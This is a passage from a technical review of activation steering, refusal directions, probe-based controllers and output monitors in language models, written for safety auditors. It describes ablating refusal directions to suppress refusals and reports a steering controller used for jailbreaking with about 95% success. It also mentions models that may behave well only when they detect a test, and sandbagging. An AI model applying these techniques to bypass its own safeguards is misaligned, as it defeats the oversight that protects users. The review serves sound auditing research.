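A misleading edit can even produce an activation that occurs naturally. Sutter and colleagues start with a deliberately absurd rule, under which sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". A competent English model doesn't follow this rule, but it probably has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that changes a verb from singular to plural. An experimenter can link the two so that patching the subject's gender changes the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues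 call the result a parasite feature.

They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a link under three assumptions:

- Moving an activation far enough one way along some direction produces one output, and moving it far enough the other way produces the other.
- Another direction separates the inputs cleanly into two groups.
- These two directions aren't parallel, and each group is narrow compared with the distance between its activations and the points where the output is sure to change.

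Suppose the groups lie below −1 and above 1 on the separating direction, so any two members of different groups are at least 2 apart. On the output direction, natural activations lie between −1 and 1, and the output is certain below −2 or above 2. To move an activation from −1 to above 2, the map must stretch a difference of 2 to more than 3, a factor of more than 1.5. The same factor stretches differences within a group, and the stretched differences must stay below 1 so that they don't cross a boundary. Each group can therefore be at most about 0.67 wide.

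None of the assumptions requires the model to connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result, under stricter assumptions, for maps that only rotate the activation space.

They built the gender-to-number link in Pythia-1b, which has one billion parameters. They also examined a more plausible feature, the carry in addition, in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units column to the tens. Patching in a "no carry" value from another sum should lower the model's answer from 91 to 81. They found a two-dimensional edit that usually produced this kind of change.

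But within that plane, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, while moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. Removing the plane reduced accuracy only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that addition hardly depends on the plane, but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts. In the same kind of map for subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

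Sutter and colleagues suspect that probes and sparse autoencoder features could have the same problem. If suppressing a direction that detects tests also weakened refusals by an unrelated route, the model could look as though it had behaved well only because it detected the test. Checking for off-distribution states might not expose the mistake, because a parasite feature can lead to a state that the model reaches naturally from other inputs.

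### Steering compared with the model's own activations

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether successful steering recreates the activation a model has when it performs the same task without steering. The study used function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task.

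One task was translation from English to Spanish. A correct prompt gives ten words with their translations, then a new word. A shuffled prompt contains the same words with the translations mixed up, so "dog" might be paired with "gato". Each edit changes the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt. Shih and colleagues score each edit by how much it favours the right answer over an alternative. A score of 1 means the edit gains as much as copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

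| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations from the chosen layer onwards | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector shrunk to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
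| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying in the real activation at that layer had almost no effect, though it should have worked if steering worked by restoring the natural activation. The steering vectors were also much longer than the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they did almost nothing.

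The steering vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen, where a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed Qwen's response to a representation of the past tense.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. Copying one activation may also fail because later layers can still read the mixed-up examples at earlier tokens. The model could represent the task across several positions or layers, which this experiment wouldn't detect.

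Shih and colleagues also subtracted the steering vector at a later layer. The task-specific effect survived only when they did this late in the network, so they found no sign that the model had quickly converted the edit into a lasting task state. But subtracting such a large vector is itself drastic and could push an activation out of a basin it had already settled into.

### Evidence for three kinds of claim

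An edit can change the value a model computes from, not just its answer. Suppose a model keeping a running total has just written 5, and an edit changes its internal value for the total to 7. If the model computes from the edited value, it should answer 9 to "add 2" and 14 to "double it". An edit that only pushes the model towards writing 9 would not produce 14 in the second case.

Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models they had trained to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed the internal representation of one part of the state while leaving the written text alone. The model's next step followed from the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed with it. Models trained only to give the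 final answer didn't respond this way.

A function vector produced the desired next step 64% of the time on the first version of the task, but at most 13.4% of the edit, measured by squared length, lay in the directions that held the state. Someone who checked only the answers could have mistaken it for an edit to that state.

Shih and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence depending on the claim.

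| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The edit directly changes the answer | The answer changes when the edit is made just before the output |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Behaviour changes when the edit is made before later layers |
| The edit changes a state the model computes from | The edit writes a different value, and the results of several different next operations all follow from it |

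When a steering edit at a middle layer makes a model write malicious code, the auditor has evidence for the second claim. But she hasn't shown that the unedited model would write the code, or that it would use the same pathway if it did. She can compare the edit with the model's natural changes in activation, try other directions of the same length, and confine later neurons to their natural ranges. Each check can expose a misleading explanation, but passing all three wouldn't rule out a pathway made of ordinary neuron values in an unusual combination.

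An unnatural mechanism may be acceptable if a company ships the model with the edit running. Dormant changes still matter, because a user may supply a context in which an unnoticed internal change alters the answer.

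## How far one direction can move a behaviour

An edit may work only on the prompts the experimenter tried, even if it works through the model's own mechanism. Steering works best on refusal of harmful requests, because a single direction can switch refusal on and off. Other traits respond less reliably, and their vectors often cause unintended changes in behaviour.

### One direction for refusing harmful requests

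Evidence suggests that a direction controls a behaviour when adding the direction brings out the behaviour where it wouldn't normally appear, and ablating the direction suppresses the behaviour where it would. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported both results for refusal, using a single vector. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports that the finding held in 13 models.

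A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, as well as what they called concept cones. A cone contains every sum of a few vectors with non-negative weights, so a cone built from two vectors is a wedge with infinitely many directions in it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, therefore asked how many directions it takes to control refusal fully. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if both addition and ablation work better as the number of directions rises to t, and hardly improve beyond that. With k directions as the rows of a matrix V, the two edits are

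h' = h + Vᵀα and h' = h − Ph,

where α holds one strength per direction and P projects onto the space that the directions span. An edit counts as successful only if the answer stays coherent.

Wang and colleagues separated two kinds of refusal. The first is the refusal of harmful requests, which comes from the model's safety training. The second is refusal in general, which they produced by telling the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. They extracted between one and five directions for each kind and tested them on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

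A single direction could steer refusal from safety training. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests about as reliably as adding several directions, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests. The same ablation did little when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. In Llama, ablating five directions extracted for general refusal also left these refusals in place. In Qwen, the ablation changed the refusals but made the answers much less coherent.

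These failures don't prove that general refusal needs more than five dimensions, because reading the general directions at a better position might have helped. Wang and colleagues read them at the end of written answers, and read the safety directions at the end of prompts. Ye and colleagues found that vectors read at the end of a prompt work far better than vectors averaged over an answer. The safety direction's failure on general refusal is firmer evidence, because the same edit worked on one kind of prompt but not the other. That failure is also easy to explain, since a model that refuses because the prompt tells it to is following an instruction.

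Wang and colleagues also report that several distinct directions control safety refusal about equally well. They extracted directions by averaging the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, by singular value decomposition, and by principal component analysis. Singular value decomposition often gives nearly the same direction as the average, so success with both is weak evidence that distinct directions work. Principal component analysis, which subtracts the average before finding directions, worked in Qwen but not in Llama.

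### Several directions that pass the same test

If several directions each pass the test, an auditor can't assume that suppressing one will suppress the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activation, a and b, add up to more than 1. Both numbers are 0.8 on every harmful prompt the auditor tries. The table shows a + b before and after she ablates one direction.

| Activation (a, b) | No edit | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate the diagonal |
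|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8), tested | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5), untested | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0), untested | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

On the tested prompts, ablating any of the three directions stops the refusal. Adding 2 along any of them also makes the model refuse a harmless prompt at (0, 0). Each therefore looks like "the refusal direction", and the auditor can't tell from her tests which of the three she has found. Only ablating the diagonal also suppresses refusal on the untested prompts.

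The behaviour in this example could be a dangerous one, such as writing malicious code, instead of refusal. If the auditor ablates a and the behaviour disappears, she has evidence of suppression only for prompts like the ones she tested, because a prompt that works through b alone would still produce the code. Even ablating the diagonal would not be enough to prevent it if the model also wrote such code whenever a third number, c, was high. General refusal seems to be such a case, since it persists after the direction that controls safety refusal is removed.

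If a second direction also produces a behaviour, the claim that steering can elicit it still holds, but to support a claim of suppression, the auditor has to block the second direction too. Ablating more directions at once would block more ways of producing the behaviour, but it can also damage the model. In Qwen, answers started becoming incoherent when Wang and colleagues ablated three or more of the safety directions.

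### Reversals across 36 datasets

Panickssery and colleagues' method, contrastive activation addition, averages the differences between paired examples and works for many traits besides refusal. Braun and colleagues found that it moved about a third of samples the wrong way. They counted a sample as moving the wrong way whenever steering reduced the wanted answer's lead in score over the other answer, even if the model's choice stayed the same, so the share of answers that switched to the unwanted option may be much smaller.

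Braun and colleagues found reversals with all seven prompt formats they used to build vectors. The overall share of samples that reversed ranged from 29% to 43%, depending on the format. On the six datasets that responded worst, about half the samples moved the wrong way, and with some formats the average shift was also in the wrong direction.

Collecting more examples makes a vector more stable but doesn't necessarily make it reliable. Vectors for the same trait varied widely between random draws of 5 to 30 examples, but were almost identical with 200 to 500 examples, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Braun and colleagues still found the reversals in their main tests, which used 250 examples.

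Agreement in direction among the individual differences predicted success better. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) both point almost exactly along their average, (1, 0). The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but both point well away from it. Datasets whose differences pointed in similar directions gave larger effects and fewer reversals.

Another good predictor was how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the line between their means and calculated

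d' = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ is a group's mean on that line and σ its standard deviation. If the means are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give d' = 4 and almost no overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give d' = 1, and the groups overlap heavily.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this to six models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of how strongly a model responded to steering was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The correlation was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation. In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction.

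An auditor could use such a ratio to discard poor vectors before generating any steered text. The ratio is less informative about individual prompts, because the study measured only the average response to a change in strength. Both studies also relied on multiple-choice questions.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

In free text, steering can fail by doing too little or by making the answer incoherent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, using 1.4 million steered answers from three small models. They covered 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring friend, and tried many steering strengths on 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered.

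Between 11% and 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and the method. These figures average over all steering strengths, including those plainly too weak or too strong, so they understate what a vector can do at a tuned strength. Success typically rose with strength and then fell, but the best range differed greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. Surface features such as punctuation were harder to steer than tone or topic.

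Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's activations during the first six tokens of the steered answer. They scored it with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score across the three labels. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 on concepts from its training set and 0.72 on new ones.

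The classifier correctly labelled 87% to 93% of over-steered answers, but it mislabelled 20% to 37% of successful answers as under-steered. The second error is more serious for an auditor looking for a dangerous behaviour, because she would dismiss settings that produce it. The classifier is safer for deciding which strengths to try first. When Fan and colleagues tested up to 20 strengths in the order it recommended, they found a working strength almost as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

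### Setting a budget for lost capability

A strong enough steering vector can change a behaviour but also make the model worse at other tasks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how far contrastive activation addition can shift a behaviour before the model degrades too much. It tests four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven traits: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

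Raj first chose a layer for each trait by adding the vector at every layer, with strengths of −1 and 1, to find where the two results differed most. Raj then tested nine strengths between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around that point and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so a layer that suits one model may be a poor choice for another.

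The next step was to choose a strength without losing too much accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions and HellaSwag for common sense. Because a small measured loss could be luck, Raj used a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, obtained by resampling the questions 10,000 times. If L_k(α) is that bound for benchmark k at strength α, the strength is allowed under a budget ε when

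min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε.

The budgets allowed losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. For example, if a strength's lower bounds on the three benchmarks are −0.8, −2.4 and −1.1 points, the worst is −2.4, so the strength fails the 1-point budget but meets the 3-point one. For each budget, Raj picked the allowed strength that moved the behaviour most, or zero if none helped. The largest allowed gains at the three budgets make up what Raj calls the behaviour–capability frontier.

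### How much of the frontier held up

Raj then fixed every choice and tested them on new questions. Four models, seven traits and two directions of steering gave 56 cases per budget. A case passed if the lower confidence bound on the behavioural gain was above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed on new questions | Share of nonzero cases |
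|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions. Across all the distinct settings chosen at any budget, the vectors raised the probability of the answer showing the trait by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. This is a modest effect, given that the edit could push the model as far as the budget allowed.

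Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the capability tests. Of the 24 vectors, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within budget on all three benchmarks. Raj notes that some of these failures may be due to small samples rather than real damage. Suppose steering changes 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change is more than one point below zero, so the vector fails. Choosing steering strengths that only just met the budget on the first set of questions also favours lucky results, which are less likely to repeat on the second set.

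To check that the gains came from the trait vectors, Raj compared them with three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length;
- vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled;
- random directions scaled to disturb the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

The average gain for each kind of control was close to zero in every model, so a large disturbance alone probably would not have had the same effect. In the Qwen task that Shih and colleagues studied, that is a real possibility. Individual controls varied more, and in Llama 3.1 the real vector beat nearly all of its shuffled versions in only 53% of settings. Shuffling cancels the trait's direction only on average, so some shuffled vectors probably still contained a good deal of it.

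### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

A vector that stays within the budget on three benchmarks can still make the model worse at other tasks. Raj tested the vectors chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 percentage points on average, more than three times the budget. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went up by 6.6% on WikiText-2.

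The GSM8K estimate is rough because each case used only 64 problems, and in 42 of the 56 cases the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. But the average drop is large enough to show that the budget's limit on losses in science questions did not extend to mathematics.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour often changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours in three models. They steered each behaviour that responded reliably, at five strengths, and had a language model score the answers on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

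A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made answers either longer and more explanatory or shorter and plainer, whatever trait they were meant to change. However, the scores depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model agreed closely with the judge, but when Ong and colleagues compared the judge's ordering with blind human ratings on fifteen behaviours, the two matched on only four.

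Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is a common shortcut for predicting side effects. It can't work in general, because it has the same value whichever vector is used to steer, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Even the best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Across seven traits, Raj found a similarly weak rank correlation of 0.29 between the vectors' similarity and their effects on one another.

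Studies conflict on whether a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on refusals, the side effect that matters most to safety. Buchan cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which this similarity predicted how much a vector changed the success of jailbreaks. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Until someone resolves this conflict, low similarity is a poor reason to assume that a vector won't affect refusals.

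Ong and colleagues' own forecast needs no steered text. From ordinary activations they learn a matrix W that predicts how a change at the steering layer will look a few layers later, and a probe r_j that recognises behaviour j there. The predicted effect of vector v_i on behaviour j is

(W·v_i)·r_j.

Suppose v_i = (1, 0) and r_j = (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so a direct comparison predicts no effect. If the layers in between turn v_i into (0.5, −0.4), its dot product with r_j gives a forecast of −0.4, and the vector should suppress the behaviour.

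Among the tenth of effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. It was worse at predicting size, and knowing which behaviours react strongly to most vectors was a better way to identify the largest side effects. An auditor could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to check first, but would still have to run the checks because roughly a quarter to a third of the predicted signs were wrong.

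### The same vector on different prompts

An auditor who relies on a vector needs it to work on prompts unlike the ones used to build it. Raj tested this by building sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and applying them to political questions, and vice versa. The average effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, but was statistically clear in only 9. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new one.

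The losses were uneven. In Llama 2, a vector that reduced sycophancy by 13 percentage points on research questions reduced it by less than 1 point on political ones. In Mistral, a vector that slightly reduced sycophancy on research questions slightly increased it on political ones. Hallucination vectors did better, with 7 of 8 moving the answers in the right direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

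Switching from multiple-choice questions to free text caused more trouble. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended questions per trait and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Trait | Steered away from the trait | No steering | Steered towards the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
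| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and steering away from hallucination made it slightly worse. Raj had chosen these vectors for their effect on multiple-choice answers within the 3-point budget. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, and the averages leave out some of the worst failures. Steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal produced endless answers to 7 of the 24 questions, which Raj excluded before scoring.

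Wording alone can also make a difference. Buchan tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B, using pairs of opposite opinions. The prompt asked the model to talk like a friend, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. On some topics the model agreed with both sides, for instance that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. At a strength of 2, the vector cut agreement on those topics from 93% to 9%. It also cut agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round, by about a fifth. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

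Buchan then halved the steering strength and compared the friendly prompt with a neutral one. Under the neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the opinions that had drawn sycophantic answers before, so the vector had almost no sycophancy to reduce. But the vector still lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, while under the friendly prompt that agreement dropped by only 3%.

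The gap between the two wordings may be smaller than it appears. In a separate test of different strengths under the friendly wording, agreement with correct facts was 78% at this same strength, which suggests that the drop under that wording is larger than 3%. The comparison also covers only one model and a small set of statements. Still, the neutral wording is closer to how many people would ask a factual question, and under it the vector made the model less accurate with almost no benefit.

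## Controllers that promise a bound on internal states

A steering vector of fixed strength changes every answer and can worsen ones that needed no change, as Buchan's sycophancy vector did under a neutral prompt. A controller can avoid some of this damage by measuring each activation and editing it only if the measurement exceeds a limit. Some controllers come with a proof that the edited activation will stay within the limit, but an auditor can use that proof only if it can be turned into a bound on the text.

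### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, reserve the word "control" for methods with such a guarantee and use "steering" for methods that only push in a direction. Their own method, Linear Semantic Control, starts from a linear probe, which scores an activation h by its dot product w·h with a learned vector w. Suppose a higher score means more toxic text, and c is the highest score allowed. If w·h is at most c, the method leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it makes the shortest edit θ for which

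w·(h + θ) ≤ c.

Only the part of θ along w changes the score. Any part perpendicular to w makes the edit longer without lowering the score, so the shortest edit has the form θ = tw for some number t. It brings the score down exactly to c, because going further would take a longer edit. This gives w·h + t‖w‖² = c, so t = (c − w·h)/‖w‖² and

h' = h − ((w·h − c)/‖w‖²)w.

With w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and c = 5, the score is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The edit subtracts 0.2 × (3, 4), which gives h' = (1.4, 0.2), and the new score is 3 × 1.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 5. An activation at (0, 1) has a score of 4, which is already below 5, so the edit doesn't change it. If c were 0 instead, the edit would move h to (0.8, −0.6), the same result as ablating the direction.

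Cheng and Amo Alonso's probes convert the score into a probability, so users can set a limit on that probability. A limit of p corresponds to c = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −4.6 for p = 0.01. Users can also set a lower limit to keep the probability within a range.

Cheng and Amo Alonso find the smallest edit at each layer separately. Minimizing the total edit across all layers would be ideal, but each edit changes the input to later layers, which makes that problem too hard to solve while the model is generating text. The total edit may be larger than necessary, but every controlled layer still meets its limit.

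### Toxicity, sentiment and language

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B. For toxicity and sentiment, they trained a probe at each layer on about 24,000 texts scored by an existing classifier. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. The test prompts were ten words long, and half of them had led the uncontrolled model to write something toxic or negative.

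The probe scores ended up in the chosen range in every model, as the formula requires. Lowering the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative answers, but even extreme limits didn't eliminate them. LiSeCo could shift sentiment over a wider range than toxicity. It reduced negative text about as well as the best competing method and better than the others. Its answers remained about as natural as uncontrolled ones, judging by how well another language model could predict them.

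Cheng and Amo Alonso also used the method to switch the models from English to Spanish, then tried it on kinds of text the probes hadn't been trained on. The table shows the average probability a language classifier gave to the output being Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
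| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The formula works for any activation, so the guarantee about the probe held in all twelve cases, including the one with a score of 0.287. But Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. This may be because the probe had learned only to separate English from Spanish, not Spanish from Portuguese.

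### From a probe score to a safe answer

In an appendix, Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which controlling the activation also controls the text. For every possible activation, the probe's score must equal the score that the text would get after the remaining layers have done their work. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. In practice, an auditor who relies on the probe has to make three assumptions:

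- The probe is accurate on edited activations.
- Later layers preserve the property that the probe measures.
- Keeping the property within the limit at every token keeps it within the limit for the whole answer.

A probe can classify natural activations perfectly and still fail on edited ones. Suppose that on natural text h₂ is always half of h₁, and that the model writes something toxic whenever h₁ is above 1. A probe with the score 3h₁ + 4h₂ then gives 5h₁, so a limit of 5 separates toic from harmless text without error. The activation (2, 1) leads to toxic text and scores 10. An edit that moves it to (1.4, 0.2) meets the limit, but the text is still toxic because h₁ is still above 1. The probe was accurate because h₂ was always half of h₁, and the edit changed that. An auditor who only reads a probe, for example to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), doesn't cause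 this problem because she doesn't change the activation.

Later layers can also undo an edit, as Patrawala and colleagues found when they rescaled layers' outputs. When Cheng and Amo Alonso controlled every layer from the eighth onwards in the Spanish task, the average probability was 0.987 in Llama and 0.919 in Gemma. Controlling only the middle layer gave 0.783 in Llama and 0.456 in Gemma. Gemma's figure was also 0.456 when they controlled only the first layer or all the layers before the eighth, which suggests that none of these edits had an effect. Controlling only the last layer, where no later layer can undo the edit, gave between 0.400 and 0.446 in the three models. A direction that is good for recognising a language may therefore be of little use for changing it, which fits Zou and colleagues' warning about reading and control.

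The assumption about whole answers is harder to test. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the probes on the last token of complete texts, but the controller applies them to unfinished texts, and a sentence can become toxic with its final word. An edit also can't change words the model has already written. The method worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property.

Small errors also add up across tokens. If each token has at most a 0.1% chance of making the answer toxic despite the edit, the chance for a 100-token answer could be as high as 10%. To keep it to at most 1%, the auditor would need to show that the chance per token is at most 0.01%. It would be simpler to sample the controlled model's answers and use a formula like the one in *GenCtrl* to bound how often they are toxic. That bound would apply directly to the text and wouldn't depend on the probe's accuracy.

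### Feedback from layer to layer

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* uses a method that engineers developed for machines, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It treats the layers as successive moments in time. The error r(k) at layer k is the average activation for the desired kind of text minus the average for the text to be steered. The edit is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1)),

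where K_p, K_i and K_d are fixed numbers. The first term responds to the current error, the sum to errors at earlier layers, and the last term to how quickly the error is changing. If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third edit is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65.

Ordinary difference-of-means steering has only the first term. Suppose the edit removes half the error at each layer, while differences between prompts add 1. The error e then settles at 2, where e = 0.5e + 1. With the sum included, the edit keeps growing until it cancels the added 1 and the error settles at zero. The sum can make the edit overshoot the target first, and the last term reduces the overshoot.

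The paper proves that the error stays bounded if the layers don't amplify errors too much and the constants are small enough. However, the sum can cancel only the part of the disturbance that lies in directions the edits can influence.

The proof also applies only to the average activation. If one prompt has an error of 5 and another has an error of −5, the average error is zero although neither activation is on target. The controller uses feedback only while the researchers compute the vectors from training prompts. The finished vectors are the same for every user and don't adjust to the user's prompt. LiSeCo, by contrast, measures each activation before editing it.

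In tests with 1,000 prompts, the share of answers that a toxicity classifier labeled toxic fell from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. With a language model as the judge, the remaining shares were 2.90% and 4.36%, about six times as high. An auditor's estimate of the remaining risk therefore depends heavily on the scoring method.

The paper also uses the controller for jailbreaking, which succeeded in 94.85% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 93.26% for ordinary difference-of-means steering. The stability proof applies to both uses because it concerns only how closely the average activation approaches its target, whatever that target is.

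### Warnings before harmful text appears

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, define their target in terms of the text. In robotics, a backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system will end up in a failure, such as a collision, at some point within a given time. For a language model, the failure is an offensive answer. Let c be the probability that a classifier gives to the text being offensive so far, and let ℓ = 0.5 − c, so that ℓ is zero or less when the text counts as offensive. The value of the current state z_t is the lowest ℓ from now to the end of the answer:

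V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_τ) for τ from t to T.

If ℓ will be 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 over the next four tokens, V is already −0.1 at the first token. A monitor with access to V could stop the answer before the offensive words appeared.

If V were exact, this would be a guarantee about the text, at least as the classifier judges it. But Karnik and Bansal have to estimate V with a small neural network trained on examples, and they give no bound on the network's error. They also assume that the model always picks its top-scoring token, so each state has only one continuation. A chatbot that samples its tokens can continue the same text in many ways, and some may be harmful even if one is safe.

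The monitor also uses a simplified state. It reads only the latest token's activation at layer 20, while the transformer's full state includes cached information about every earlier token. That activation may in principle be enough to determine what follows, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, but the differences can be too small for a trained network to distinguish.

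On Llama 2 7B, the monitor caught 98.5% of offensive answers and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of this model's answers on one test set were offensive, and at that rate roughly three in five alarms would be false. Another version of the monitor, trained only on whether the finished answer was offensive, caught 96.0% and passed 84.0% but tended to raise the alarm later. Karnik and Bansal report that the first version gave 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average.

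When V falls below a threshold, their controller tries random edits up to a fixed length and applies the one with the highest estimated V. Nothing guarantees that any of these edits leads to a safe answer. The network was trained on unedited activations, so its estimates for edited ones could also be wrong, in the same way as LiSeCo's probe scores.

Karnik and Bansal tested the controller on prompts that had led to offensive answers without it. With the controller, 85% of the answers became inoffensive in Qwen2-1.5B and 54% in Falcon-7B, with Llama 2, Ministral-8B and gpt-oss-20b in between. The classifier that scored these answers had also supplied the training target, so human raters might find less improvement. Inoffensive answers weren't always sensible, and one steered answer included an instruction to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

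### When a monitor's input leaves out what matters

A monitor can fail because it was poorly trained or because its input lacks the information it needs. Li and Shen (2026) separate these cases in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*. Their controller uses a few sparse autoencoder features to choose whether the model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist. An input is decision-sufficient if the best possible controller using it does as well on average as the best controller with full information.

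One example uses two on/off features in SmolLM2, a small open model. Two requests under the same policy switch both features off, so any controller must treat them alike. Human raters scored each response from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

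A controller that could distinguish the two requests would assist with the meeting and refuse to fabricate documents, for an average loss of 0.050. If it can't distinguish them, its best option is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The difference of 0.2625 is the information gap, and more training on the same input can't close it. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it isn't typical.

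In general, they divide a trained controller's excess loss into three parts:

excess loss = information gap + rule gap + fitting gap.

The rule gap comes from restricting the controller to a certain kind of rule, such as linear ones. The fitting gap comes from failing to find the best rule of that kind. An auditor who sees only the total gap can't tell whether the monitor needs more training or a different input.

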